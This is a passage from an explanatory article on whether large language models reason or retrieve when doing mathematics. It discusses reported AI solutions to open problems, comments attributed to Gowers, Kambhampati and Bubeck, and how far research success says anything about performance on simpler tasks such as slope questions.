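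In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls extraordinarily impressive. One of them, as Gowers (2026) explains in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, concerns a number from Ramsey theory. If every pair of points is joined by a line in one of k colours, this number is the fewest points that guarantee a triangle of a single colour. It is 6 for two colours and 17 for three, and OpenAI's result shows that it grows faster than exponentially with k. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime.

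If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in the training data. The models may well have retrieved known methods, but they had to adapt or combine them in ways not found in any training document. Retrieving known answers or worked solutions therefore can't fully explain what the strongest models do. Mathematicians also often build something new from familiar parts, which is close to what Chollet once said language models could not do on their own.

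Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times", but he still doubts the usual explanations for this success. He says advanced systems work partly because ordinary software often guides and checks their output. A system that can check its attempts could find a new proof by trying a huge number of combinations, most of them useless. But Bubeck says the model behind the unit distance result reasoned as a person would, without a proof checker. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, so outsiders can't examine the original.

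Gowers observes that nearly all of the most famous of these results are counterexamples rather than proofs. He notes that models have also proved difficult statements and that it is not always clear what counts as a counterexample, so the pattern may not reflect a talent for trying many candidates. In August, he still thought models were not better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics.

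None of this shows how a particular model answers an elementary slope question. The models that produced the proofs are much stronger than the Llama and Cohere models that researchers have examined in detail on slope questions, sums and word problems. Success at research mathematics is also a poor guide to performance on simpler tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up, according to Pixel Magazine.

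Even a model that could derive the slope formula would rarely need to. A mathematician who is asked for a slope uses the formula from memory, and the strongest models were probably trained on it in every common wording. They could therefore be solving the tank story with one shared method or with many well-practised templates. Researchers would have to examine the models' internal activity to find out which, but the companies that develop these models keep their inner workings secret.
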